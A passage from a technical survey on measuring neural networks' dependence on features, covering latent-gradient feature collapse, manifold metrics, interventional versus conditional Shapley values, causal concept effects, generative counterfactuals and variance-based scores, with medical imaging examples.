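The gradient of $x_2$ with respect to this code is $(0.8,\,0.6)$. A step of size $t$ along it raises $x_1$ by $0.8t$ and $x_2$ by $(0.64+0.36)t=t$. The input moves along $(0.8,\,1)$, which is $\Sigma e_2$, the second column of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Setting $t=-x_2$ brings $x_2$ to 0 and changes $x_1$ to $x_1-0.8x_2$. For example, the input $(0.5,\,1)$ moves to $(-0.3,\,0)$, which flips the network's answer.

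To find the accuracy, we need the probability that $x_1$ and $x_1-0.8x_2$ have the same sign. Their covariance is $1-0.64=0.36$ and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.6, so their correlation is 0.6. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation $r$ have the same sign with probability $1-\arccos(r)/\pi$, which gives

$$1-\frac{\arccos 0.6}{\pi}=1-\frac{\arcsin 0.8}{\pi}\approx 0.705 .$$

The network has lost 59% of its advantage over guessing because of a feature it never uses. For any positive correlation $\rho$, the accuracy is $1-\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, or 0.83 at $\rho=0.5$ and 0.60 at $\rho=0.95$. Random linear features are a poor control for this error because few of them correlate as strongly with what the network uses as a real companion feature does.

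### The direction depends on the latent coordinates

The same thing happens with any decoder. Following the latent gradient $J^{\top}\nabla f$ moves the data along

$$J J^{\top}\,\nabla f ,$$

where $J$ is the decoder's Jacobian. In the example, $JJ^{\top}=\Sigma$. Now describe the same manifold with new latent coordinates $w$, where $z=h(w)$ and $h$ has the Jacobian $H$. The decoder can still produce exactly the same inputs, but its Jacobian is now $JH$, and the data move along $JHH^{\top}J^{\top}\nabla f$. The matrix $HH^{\top}$ can be any symmetric positive definite matrix. With a suitable choice of coordinates, the collapse can therefore follow any tangent direction in which the feature rises.

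*Diffeomorphic Optimization* (Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent in latent space amounts to gradient descent on the data manifold, apart from an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. The result holds for one particular way of measuring the length of small changes, the metric carried over from the latent space. Steepest descent needs a metric because "steepest" means the greatest change in the feature per unit of length. The plain latent gradient is steepest if one unit of change in the latent code always counts as one unit of length, however far the input moves.

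Multiplying the latent gradient by $(J^{\top}J)^{-1}$, the correction for the scale of the code, amounts to measuring length in ambient space instead. The data then move along

$$J(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}\,\nabla f=P_T\nabla f ,$$

the projection of the feature's gradient onto the tangent space. Replacing $J$ with $JH$ leaves this expression unchanged, because every $H$ cancels. Pegios and colleagues point out the same invariance for their own corrected paths. In the two-variable example the data fill the whole plane, so $P_T$ is the identity, $x_1$ stays fixed and accuracy is 1 with either code.

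Requiring the codes to follow a standard normal distribution doesn't determine the coordinates uniquely. Rotating all codes by the same angle leaves the path of the collapse unchanged, since $HH^{\top}$ is then the identity. But rotating each code by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin changes the path, because $HH^{\top}$ is no longer the identity, even though the codes remain standard normal and the decoder can still generate the same images with the same probabilities. Retraining the autoencoder could therefore change the measured dependency even if the new model describes the data equally well.

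Latent distances vary in this way in trained models. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, trained 30 models from different random starts on three classes of handwritten digits, and did the same with photographs of faces. They measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in every model. Distances along the decoder's output varied less from model to model than straight-line distances between codes. They also prove that lengths and angles measured along the manifold are the same for any two models that fit the same distribution, provided that both decoders produce the same set of images and neither gives two codes the same image. Ordinary variational autoencoders can give two codes the same image, and the experiments tested distances rather than the directions a collapse follows. Still, these results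 are a good reason to expect the projected gradient to be more stable under retraining.

### What each metric measures

A stable answer is not necessarily relevant. In the Gaussian example, each of the two directions is the correct answer to a different question.

The projected gradient gives the interventional answer here, because it changes $x_2$ without changing $x_1$. The latent gradient gives the conditional answer, because the 0.8 in its direction is the slope of the regression of $x_1$ on $x_2$, so $x_1$ changes by as much as one would expect from the data. After the conditional collapse, $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.6, as it does among real inputs with $x_2=0$. The interventional collapse leaves the standard deviation at 1, so about 7% of the collapsed inputs have $x_1$ more than 1.8 (three times 0.6) from zero, compared with 0.3% of real inputs with $x_2=0$. All of the collapsed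 inputs count as on-manifold, since the manifold is the whole plane, but some are very unusual.

The conditional interpretation is exact only for normally distributed data with a linear decoder and independent, standard normal codes. With a curved decoder, how far the companion features move also depends on arbitrary details of the coordinates, such as the twist described above, so the resulting accuracy may not be a valid answer to either question.

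The ambient metric isn't neutral either, because it depends on how the data was recorded. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be systolic and diastolic blood pressure, both rescaled. Another clinic might record $x_2$ and the pulse pressure, $d=x_1-x_2$. A network for this clinic that answers with the sign of $d+x_2$ gives every patient the same answer as before. Collapsing $x_2$ now holds $d$ fixed, so $x_1$ becomes $x_1-x_2$ and accuracy falls to 0.602. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of metric on the observations directly affects their distances. They argue that units of measurement usually make the choice easier, but both clinics here use the same units.

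For images, the usual ambient metric is distance in pixel values. Following the projected gradient therefore changes the target feature while altering the pixels as little as possible, but it may also change other named features. Under any metric, making an ellipse larger also increases its total brightness.

With a normalising flow, the ambient metric fails altogether because the tangent space is the whole ambient space, so the collapse follows the raw pixel gradient and produces smears. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) shows that latent gradient steps avoid this because the latent metric shrinks movement perpendicular to the data. The two-variable example shows a mild version of this effect. Its decoder has singular values of about 1.34 along $(1,1)$ and 0.45 along $(1,-1)$. Multiplying by $JJ^{\top}$ weights each direction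 by the square of its singular value, so movement along $(1,1)$ gets nine times the weight of movement along $(1,-1)$. In a flow, this weighting suppresses static, but it also makes correlated features move together. Winkler and colleagues note that the directions with larger singular values approximately span the tangent space, so one could project onto those directions, which would suppress static without favouring some tangent directions over others.

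Treating latent space as flat can be correct for measuring dependency, since in the Gaussian case the flat latent metric is the one that gives the conditional answer. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) criticises this common practice, arguing that distances and directions in a flat latent space misrepresent the data manifold, but that criticism is too broad when applied to measuring dependency.

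Pegios and colleagues also try a metric that measures length by how much the classifier's last hidden layer changes. It suits their aim of finding smooth routes to a different answer, but it would be a poor choice for a collapse. It favours the ways of changing the target feature that change this layer least, so it would tend to understate dependency. The collapsed images would also differ between classifiers.

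### Holding companion features fixed

To get an interventional answer about named features, one can remove from the latent direction whatever would change the companions. Let $u=J^{\top}\nabla f$ be the latent gradient of the target, and let the columns of $C$ be the latent gradients of the companion features. The corrected direction is

$$v=u-C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}u .$$

The vector $v$ is perpendicular to every companion's gradient, so a small step along it leaves the companions unchanged. The target still changes, at the rate $\lVert v\rVert^2$, unless $v$ is zero.

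In the example, the latent gradient of $x_2$ is $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and that of $x_1$ is $(1,\,0)$. Removing the part of the $x_2$ gradient along $(1,\,0)$ leaves $(0,\,0.6)$, which decodes to $(0,\,0.36)$. Now $x_1$ stays fixed, and accuracy after collapse is 1, even with the code that previously gave 0.705.

For curved features, the companions stay constant only to first order, so the user has to recompute $C$ at every step and correct any drift. Even without this correction, the user should measure the companions before and after the collapse, because the measurements show how far they moved.

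The correction holds fixed only the features on the list. If the code has $k$ numbers and the user holds $m$ independent companions fixed, $k-m$ dimensions of movement remain. When only one remains, as in the example, the metric no longer matters. With twenty code numbers and three companions, the metric still determines how the unlisted features change. Adding companions leaves fewer dimensions, but a long list can make it impossible for the target to change. For example, a hippocampus cannot change in volume while its outline stays fixed. The list should also leave out any feature whose change the user wants to count as part of the target's effect.

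The correction also fails as the correlation approaches 1. At $\rho=0.99$, the decoder becomes $x_2=0.99z_1+0.141z_2$, and the input $(2,2)$ has the code $(2,\,0.14)$. Setting $x_2$ to 0 while holding $x_1$ at 2 moves $z_2$ to about $-14$. $z_2$ is a standard normal variable, so the decoder has never been given a value near that. At $\rho=0.8$, the same change moves $z_2$ only to $-2.7$, which is unusual but occurs.

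A real autoencoder may fail at a lower correlation. The variance along $(1,-1)$, the only direction that separates the two features, is $1-\rho$. An autoencoder that drops directions with a variance below 0.05 will drop this one once the correlation exceeds 0.95. Every decoded input then has $x_1=x_2$, so the two latent gradients are parallel and $v$ is zero. The estimated manifold then contains no input that separates the features, and changing the metric cannot add one. Separating them requires new data in which they vary more independently, perhaps from another hospital or scanner.

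### Redundant features

Collapse can also miss features that a network does use. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ both equal the label $y$, which is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the network outputs the sign of $a+b$. If either feature is set to 0, the sum still has the correct sign, so accuracy doesn't change. A user who tests the features one at a time therefore concludes that the network uses neither. Collapsing both makes the sum 0 for every input and reduces accuracy to chance.

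The table compares this network with two others. A collapse of one feature holds the other fixed, and a tie counts as a guess.

| Network's answer | Accuracy, $a$ collapsed | Accuracy, $b$ collapsed | Accuracy, both collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $a$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sign of $b$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sign of $a+b$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three networks give the same output on any given real input, because $a$ and $b$ are always equal. The columns for single collapses differ only because those collapses create inputs such as $(0,1)$, which never occur. If the companion follows the target instead, every collapse gives 0.5 for every network. This shows that the pair matters, but not which member the network uses.

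Real features usually duplicate each other only in part. If $a$ and $b$ each equal $y$ plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the network's accuracy is 0.921. Collapsing one feature lowers it to 0.841, and collapsing both lowers it to 0.5. The two single drops add up to 0.16, far less than the joint drop of 0.42. A ranking by single drops will therefore place a feature with a noisy duplicate below an equally important one without a duplicate.

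To collapse several features together, put their latent gradients in the columns of a matrix $G$ and move the code along

$$G(G^{\top}G)^{-1}(b-f),$$

where $f$ and $b$ are now lists of the current feature values and the baselines. To first order, a full step brings every feature to its baseline at once. (When gradients are nearly parallel, a pseudoinverse keeps the step from blowing up.) A joint collapse often remains realistic when a single one doesn't. At $\rho=0.99$, taking $(2,2)$ to $(0,0)$ moves the code from $(2,\,0.14)$ to $(0,0)$, which is in the middle of the data.

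Ten features have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so testing them all is rarely practical. Grouping features that are highly correlated in the data, then collapsing each group as well as each of its members, takes fewer tests. If the group matters and no single member does, its members probably carry redundant evidence. If the members can't be separated, we can conclude only that the network depends on something in the group.

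### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued at length over the same choice for Shapley values, which divide a network's output for one input among the input's columns. The calculation compares outputs when only some columns are known, so the network needs values for the rest. An interventional method draws these from the whole dataset regardless of the known values, while a conditional method draws values that fit the known ones.

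Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional method. They treat the network as a physical system whose inputs cause its output, so they measure what a column does by setting its value and leaving the other columns unchanged. It doesn't matter how the corresponding properties influence each other in the world, because the number entered into the network may differ from the patient's true value. Their example has two binary columns that are always equal and a model that returns the first. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The conditional method credits each column with 0.25, although the model ignores the second, while the interventional method credits all 0.5 to the first.

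The conditional method can credit an unused column even when the correlation is imperfect. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the formula for a linear model with two standardised columns. If the model returns $x_1$, the method credits $x_2$ with $\rho x_2/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. When $\rho=0.8$ and both columns equal 1, the unused column receives 0.4 of the output and the used one 0.6. Rozenfeld also shows that the conditional values are the average of two causal analyses, one in which $x_1$ influences $x_2$ and one in which $x_2$ influences $x_1$, so the method in effect treats the correlation as causation in both directions.

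Janzing and colleagues also run numerical experiments on linear models, in which the interventional values have smaller errors. These experiments don't help to settle the dispute, because the researchers define the correct attribution as a column's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the interventional value for a linear model.

On the other side, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, argue that two models that behave identically on all real data should have the same explanation. If the other columns determine a person's sex exactly, one can replace the sex column in the model's formula with an expression in those columns. The new model doesn't use the sex column, so its interventional value for sex is zero. Yet it makes the same decision about every real person, so any discrimination remains. Frye and colleagues trained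 a network to predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional method explained both networks similarly.

Frye and colleagues also object that interventional methods test a network on combinations of values it was never trained on, where its output may be meaningless. Rozenfeld concedes that some combinations are impossible, such as someone under 16 holding a driving licence, but regards this as a practical problem that one can partly remedy. That view is reasonable for a linear model of two columns but much too optimistic for a deep network shown a smeared ellipse.

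In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's columns by Shapley value and set the top-ranked columns to their means one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. They then used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response caused by 40 of 1,000 genes. To these data they fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to give weight to only one column from a correlated group. They found more of the 40 genes with the conditional ranking.

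The loan result is unsurprising, because setting one column to its mean while holding the others fixed is itself an intervention. Real applicants may be unable to change one column without changing others. The gene experiment is better evidence, but for the claim that the conditional method helps biologists find causes. The lasso did not use some of the causal genes, and the conditional method found them because they were correlated with genes the lasso did use. That result would mislead someone who wants to know what the lasso uses. Chen and colleagues found that interventional values worked about as well when they replaced the lasso with a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes.

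*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, that the answer should depend on why the columns are correlated. If a hidden common cause produces the correlation, causal Shapley values equal the interventional ones. If one column influences the other, they also include the effect the first column has through the second. By this standard, widening ventricles should follow a shrinking hippocampus only to the extent that the shrinkage causes the widening. This is difficult to apply because a generative model trained on scans learns the correlation, not its cause.

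*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy. It mistakenly lists Frye and colleagues as supporters of the interventional method, which they oppose.

The interventional answer is better for finding out whether a network uses a feature when realistic inputs separate that feature from the ones that move with it. An accuracy of 0.705 is misleading about a network that returns the sign of $x_1$. When no realistic input separates the features, Frye and colleagues have a much stronger case, because the networks in the table above are interchangeable on the data. If a new hospital sends patients for whom $a$ and $b$ differ, the networks are no longer interchangeable, and it matters which of the two features a network uses.

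Images complicate the argument of Janzing and colleagues, because a network that reads pixels has no separate input for hippocampal volume. Pixels can be set directly, but there are many ways to change the volume shown in an image, so an intervention on volume is undefined until someone specifies what else stays the same. A collapse that holds named companion features fixed makes that choice explicit and still uses images from the estimated manifold.

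Chen and colleagues hope to remove the conflict by rewriting the inputs as independent underlying factors, for which both methods agree. The two-variable example shows that independence alone isn't enough, because the inputs can be split into independent factors in more than one way. If the factors are $x_1$ and the part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ doesn't predict, the network uses only the first. But if they are $x_2$ and the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ doesn't predict, the network uses both, and collapsing $x_2$ lowers its accuracy to 0.705 again.

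## Comparing generated inputs that differ in the feature

Another way to measure how much a network depends on a feature is to generate pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature and average the difference in the network's output. Unlike feature collapse, this gives a result in units of the output and requires no labels. One can also change an input until the network's decision changes, then measure which features changed.

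### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, work with concepts, which are features that take the value 1 or 0, such as whether a photograph contains a car. The causal concept effect of $C$ on a network $g$ is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x)\mid do(C=1)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x)\mid do(C=0)\bigr].$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means setting the concept to 1 and leaving the rest of the image unchanged, so the measure is interventional. Without the $do$, the formula would compare images that happen to contain a car with images that don't, and these may also differ in other ways.

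In their simplest example, each image shows one red or green bar, and the network classifies the bar as horizontal or vertical. The concept is the bar's colour. In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars are red but only 10% of the vertical ones are. Despite this correlation, recolouring a bar did not change the trained network's answer, so the causal concept effect is 0. For a network that is always right, however, the average output for "horizontal" is 0.9 on red bars and 0.1 on green bars, a difference of 0.8 that comes entirely from the data.

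The definition extends to continuous features by comparing a low value $a$ with a high value $b$. The score is $m(b)-m(a)$, where $m(v)$ is the network's average output when the feature is set to $v$.

### Estimating the effect with a conditional generator

A program can recolour a bar, but changing a property of a photograph usually requires a generative model. Goyal and colleagues use a conditional variational autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder both take the concept $c$ and the class label as extra inputs. The code $z$ then doesn't need to contain the concept, and the decoder $\phi(z,c)$ can produce two images that share $z$ but differ in $c$.

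One version uses only the decoder. It draws random codes $z_1,\dots,z_n$, decodes each of them twice and computes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[g(\phi(z_i,1))-g(\phi(z_i,0))\bigr].$$

The other version encodes a real image, decodes it with the opposite value of the concept, and compares the network's outputs for the original and the new image. Researchers can use this to study particular images, such as those the network gets wrong.

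To check both versions, the researchers used images whose concept they could change exactly. Besides the images of bars, they used photographs of bathrooms and showers and pasted an object into some of them, always at the same size and place. The table compares the estimates with the true effect. The last column gives the difference in average output without the $do$.

| Concept | Share with concept in each class | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Without $do$ |
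|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The decoder-only estimates are within about 0.05 of the truth, but the version with an encoder can be badly wrong. In the second row, it estimates colour's effect as 0.04 when the true effect is 0.39. This may be because the encoder's code still contains the original colour, so the new value has less effect on the decoder's output. The encoder version also compares a generated image with an original one, so reconstruction errors affect the score. Comparing the generated image with the reconstruction instead, as feature collapse does, would remove that problem.

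Red bars and an object pasted in a fixed place are easy to generate, so these results are only weak evidence that the method would work for hippocampal volume. The true effect of blonde hair in photographs of faces is unknown, so Goyal and colleagues compared the decoder's estimates with those from a second generator. The estimates were close. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde, the decoder gave 0.585 and the second generator gave 0.523. However, two generators trained on biased data can make the same error.

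### When the generator changes something else

The estimate is valid only if the generator changes the concept and nothing else. This is impossible for mutually exclusive concepts, since adding one means removing another. The generator may also have learned correlations in its training data and, for example, add cars whenever it adds bicycles. *Causal Diffusion Autoencoders* (2024) gives an example in which an earlier generator, meant to change only the blue light in a picture, changed the brightness of all the lights. A network that responds to any of the other lights would then seem to depend on the blue one.

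A generator can also fail by changing too little. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) compared several generators that were supposed to change the slant or class of handwritten digits. The one that best preserved the rest of the image did so only because it often failed to make the requested change. An evaluation therefore has to measure the target feature in the generated images as well as check that nothing else changed.

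Goyal and colleagues propose two tests for when the true effect is unknown. The first treats the class label as the concept, which should have a large effect on any accurate network. For coloured digits in ten classes, they measured an effect of 0.152. The maximum is 0.2, because moving all the probability from one class to another changes two of the ten outputs by 1. The second test adds a randomly assigned dummy concept, which should have no effect, and they measured 0.003. They point out that passing these tests doesn't show that an estimate is right. A generator that always changes two features together could pass both.

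### Scores for ellipses and hippocampi

*Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* compared feature collapse with the causal concept effect on the same networks. The researchers trained one conditional variational autoencoder per dataset and used it to generate two sets of random images for each feature, one with a low value of the feature and one with a high value. They did this once with the 25th and 75th percentiles as the low and high values, and once with the 5th and 95th.

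| Dataset | Feature | 25th and 75th percentiles | 5th and 95th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipses | Aspect ratio | 0.916 | 0.989 |
| | Size | 0.315 | 0.47 |
| | Horizontal position | 0.104 | 0.098 |
| | Vertical position | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Hippocampi | Volume | 0.407 | 0.885 |
| | Average brightness | 0.094 | 0.296 |
| | Aspect ratio | 0.076 | 0.221 |

In both datasets, the feature with the highest score is also the one whose collapse reduced accuracy to about chance. The size of the score is harder to interpret, because hippocampal volume scores 0.407 with the narrower pair of values, not far above the 0.315 for ellipse size, which is unrelated to the ellipses' labels.

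The score for volume more than doubles with the wider pair, although the network is the same. For a normally distributed feature, the 25th and 75th percentiles are 1.35 standard deviations apart and the 5th and 95th are 3.29 apart, so the wider pair gives a score 2.4 times as large if the average output $m$ rises linearly with the feature. The three hippocampus scores grew by factors of 2.2 to 3.1, so the output probably changes gradually over most of each feature's range. The score for the ellipses' aspect ratio grew by only 8%, because most of the change in output happens between the quartiles and the score can't exceed 1.

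Comparing two values can also miss a dependency completely. If a network outputs "yes" only for medium-sized ellipses, its output may be the same at both percentiles, which makes the score 0. Plotting $m$ over the whole range solves this problem. The score is also 0 if raising the feature increases the output for half of the images and decreases it equally for the other half. Averaging the absolute difference within each pair solves this.

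Jin, Dwyer and Fletcher suggest that the high score for ellipse size may come partly from the generator's loose control of features. When they asked the conditional generator for hippocampi of one volume, the volumes it produced varied much more than those after collapse. Random spread alone is unlikely to explain a score of 0.315, because it averages out unless the network responds very unevenly. To produce that score, the generator would have to make large ellipses systematically longer or rounder than small ones. Moving the aspect ratio from one quartile to the other changes the output by 0.916, so a shift of about a third of that distance could be enough. Measuring the aspect ratio of the generated ellipses would show whether this happens, but the paper doesn't report it.

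Alternatively, the network may respond to size, for instance by tending towards one answer for small ellipses, whose shape is harder to see. Collapsing size to its mean would then reduce accuracy only slightly, even though the output depends on size.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The paper reports no score for random linear features, so readers can't tell how large a score to expect from a feature that doesn't matter. It also leaves out the cell nuclei, with the explanation that the causal concept effect is defined only for two classes, but Goyal and colleagues applied it to ten classes of digits by averaging the absolute change over the classes.

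### Searching for a change of decision

All the methods so far need someone to name the target feature first. The alternative is to start from an image and follow the network's own output along the manifold:

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,J(z)^{\top}\nabla g_t(\phi(z)),$$

where $g_t$ is the output for the desired class $t$ and $\eta$ is the step size. This is the same loop as in feature collapse, with the network's output in place of the target feature. It stops when the output passes a chosen threshold. The final image is called a counterfactual, and the differences between it and the original suggest what the network responds to. The same search in pixel space usually produces an adversarial example.

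Dombrowski and colleagues define the counterfactual as the nearest image on the manifold that the network assigns to class $t$ with enough confidence. Their main version uses a normalising flow as the decoder, so encoding an image loses no information. They call the results diffeomorphic counterfactuals, after the term for a smooth map with a smooth inverse. For larger images they use generators that are only approximately invertible, which can lose detail. In both versions, the search follows the steepest path from the original and may not end at the nearest such image, which their definition requires.

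A person can look at one counterfactual, but comparing hundreds requires measurement. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, train a predictor $h_a$ for each labelled attribute $a$, such as smiling or wearing glasses, and score the attribute by

$$\frac{h_a(x')-h_a(x)}{\text{range of }a},$$

where $x$ is the original and $x'$ the counterfactual. If the feature has a formula, as aspect ratio does, one can use the formula instead of a predictor. To summarise a dataset, they add up the absolute scores. Alternatively, they reverse the sign for images that started in the positive class, which shows whether the attribute tends to raise or lower the output.

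These scores measure how much each feature changed, so features the network ignores can also receive them. Take again the network that uses only $x_1$, where the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8 and the decoder is $x_1=z_1$, $x_2=0.8z_1+0.6z_2$. The gradient of $x_1$ with respect to the code is $(1,0)$, so the search moves the input along $(1,\,0.8)$. The unused feature $x_2$ therefore gets a score 80% as large as $x_1$'s.

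### Training the generator with the classifier

A search can't reveal a feature that the generator omits. *Explaining in Style* (2021) addresses this by training the generator for the classifier under study. Its method, StylEx, uses StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network with many internal "style" coordinates that often control one visible property each. During training, the generator receives the classifier's output for the original image, and an additional loss penalises any difference between that output and the classifier's output for the rebuilt image.

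StylEx then shifts one coordinate at a time, in both directions, and measures the average change in the classifier's output. It keeps the coordinate with the largest effect, sets aside the images on which it has a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. Like the causal concept effect, the method compares generated pairs, but a person names the features only afterwards, by looking at the images.

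The researchers used 1,000 random images for each task to test how often changing up to ten coordinates reversed the classifier's decision. For a classifier that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs of retinas, the decision was reversed for 100% of images with StylEx and 0% with an ordinary StyleGAN2, which produced only healthy retinas. For sick and healthy leaves, the rates were 91.2% with StylEx and 58.2% with StyleGAN2. Training the generator with the classifier, as StylEx does, made little difference for the perceived age of faces (93.9% and 93.0%), presumably because any good generator of faces reproduces the large features that show age.

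The retina result is strong evidence that a generator can omit exactly what a classifier uses. The 100% figure is less informative about the explanations, because a generator trained against one classifier could learn to insert faint patterns that only this classifier responds to. Tests with people are evidence against this for some tasks. Participants recognised the same change in new images 93% of the time for cats and dogs, and all of them used the word "glasses" to describe the top coordinate for perceived age. These tests did not include the retinas, although the top changes in the retina images matched known signs of the disease.

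### Counterfactuals from diffusion models

In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, Ha and Bender (2025) studied a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. They used two methods based on diffusion models to search for changes to the photographs that would raise the network's estimate to about 80 for young people and lower it to about 10 for old people.

The first method changes pixels, but before each evaluation it adds some noise to the image and removes it with the diffusion model, which filters out most meaningless patterns. The second uses a diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into a short code for its general content and a noise image for fine detail. The search changes only the short code, with a small penalty for moving far from the original.

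The two methods produced different changes for the same network. The pixel method mostly changed texture, adding wrinkles or smoothing skin. The latent method changed the shape of the face and often added glasses or earrings to make someone look older. The changes also depended on the target age. For a person estimated at 20, the main change for a target age of 40 was an earring, while the changes for a target age of 80 included thinner lips and a wider neck.

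Ha and Bender then tested the effect of glasses directly by using a separate image editor to add them to several photographs. The estimated age rose by about seven years on average and by eleven in one case. This is much better evidence than the counterfactuals alone, because the test changes one named feature and uses a different generator. However, the editor also redrew the area around the eyes, where wrinkles are an obvious sign of age. Redrawing the same area without adding glasses would show how much of the seven-year increase came from the redrawing.

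### Medical images

Hospitals often have few scans with reliable labels. Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, had 12,019 images of vertebrae, but a severity grade for only 220 of the fractured ones. They trained a diffusion autoencoder without labels and then a linear classifier on its codes. If the classifier's boundary is $n\cdot z+b=0$, reflecting a code across it gives the counterfactual

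$$z'=z-2\,\frac{n\cdot z+b}{\lVert n\rVert^2}\,n .$$

Larger steps along $n$ show more severe fractures. The search is exact and needs no gradient descent, but it explains only the linear classifier trained on the codes. A hospital therefore can't use the search to examine a network it already owns.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) objects to generators in general because they explain one opaque model with another. A change in the image may reflect the generator's biases as much as the classifier's. The paper's alternative starts with a scan that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar scan that it labels diseased. The method identifies a small set of pixels in the diseased scan that is enough to produce that label, then shifts the pixels inside a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards those values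 until the label changes.

They tested this on 560 brain images and 277 images of skin lesions. On the brain images, the better version of their method reversed 85% of the decisions with changes of at most 0.25 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Two generative methods needed much larger changes. One, a generative adversarial network, produced images that were far more alike than the original scans, which supports the objection.

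The comparison is less convincing as evidence for Kelly and colleagues' own method, because it favours small changes and adversarial examples can be even smaller. They say that an edit need not be medically plausible to reveal how a classifier decides, which is true of its behaviour on the edited image. But an image with a patch of shifted pixels may be far from any real scan, and the classifier's response to it then shows little about which features it uses on patients' scans.

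Jin's 2025 dissertation describes a method between these two positions. It searches for the smallest topology-preserving deformation of a scan that reverses a medical classifier's decision. Such a deformation can stretch, shrink or bend an organ but can't tear it, fold it over or make a hole in it. The Jacobian determinant of the map $\eta$ that moves each point of the scan gives the local change in volume, so integrating it over an organ gives the organ's new volume. Here $\eta$ is a diffeomorphism that acts on positions within the scan, whereas the diffeomorphism in the work of Dombrowski and colleagues maps codes to images.

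Allowing only deformations that preserve topology makes the result easy to describe in anatomical terms, but it limits the search to changes in shape. If a classifier relies on brightness or small lesions, a deformation may still reverse its decision, and the explanation will then leave those features out. Preserving topology also doesn't guarantee realism, because a hippocampus can bend without tearing into a shape that no patient has.

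### What each direction can find

Comparing generated pairs works better than a search when a doctor wants to know whether a classifier uses hippocampal volume, because it tests that feature on every image and gives a number for the whole dataset. But it can't reveal that the classifier also responds to a mark left by the scanner, because nobody would think to generate pairs that differ in that mark. A search can find the mark, as in the glasses example, if the generator can produce it.

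A search that leaves a feature unchanged is weak evidence that the network does not use it. Suppose a network uses the shrinkage of the hippocampus, $a$, and the width of the ventricles, $t$, and classifies a person as a patient when the larger of the two is above 0. A healthy person has $a=-0.2$ and $t=-0.5$. If the code consists of these two numbers, the gradient points along $a$ alone, and the search stops when $a$ reaches 0. The search never changes $t$, although raising it by a little over 0.5 would also have reversed the decision. Starting from a patient with $a=0.5$ and $t=0.3$, the search has to lower both. Running the search in both directions from many images therefore finds more of the features a network uses, and each can then be tested directly.

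## Measuring how much of the output's variance a feature explains

A classifier's output varies from scan to scan. If it varies much less among scans with the same hippocampal volume, then volume explains much of the variation. Jin, Zhu and Fletcher's method, which followed feature collapse, measures a feature's importance by the share of the output's variance that the feature explains. Computing this share requires no baseline value and, when there are enough test images, no generated images.

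### Splitting the variance

For a network output $g(x)$ and a target feature $f(x)$, the law of total variance states that

$$\operatorname{Var}(g)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g\mid f]\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(g\mid f)\bigr].$$

The first term on the right is the explained variance, which measures how much the average output differs between feature values. The other term is the variance that remains among images with the same feature value. The score is

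$$R_f=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(x)\mid f(x)]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(g(x)\bigr)} .$$

Suppose a network assigns disease probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to two scans with small hippocampi, and 0.3 and 0.1 to two scans with large hippocampi. The group averages are 0.7 and 0.2, each 0.25 from the overall average, so the explained variance is $0.25^2=0.0625$. The variances within the groups are 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.025. The score is the explained variance divided by the total variance, $0.0625/0.0875$, or about 0.71.

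The score, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the output's variance explained by the best possible prediction from the feature alone. That prediction can follow any curve, so the score also detects a network that outputs "yes" only for medium-sized ellipses, which a comparison of two percentiles can miss.

### Estimating the score from real images

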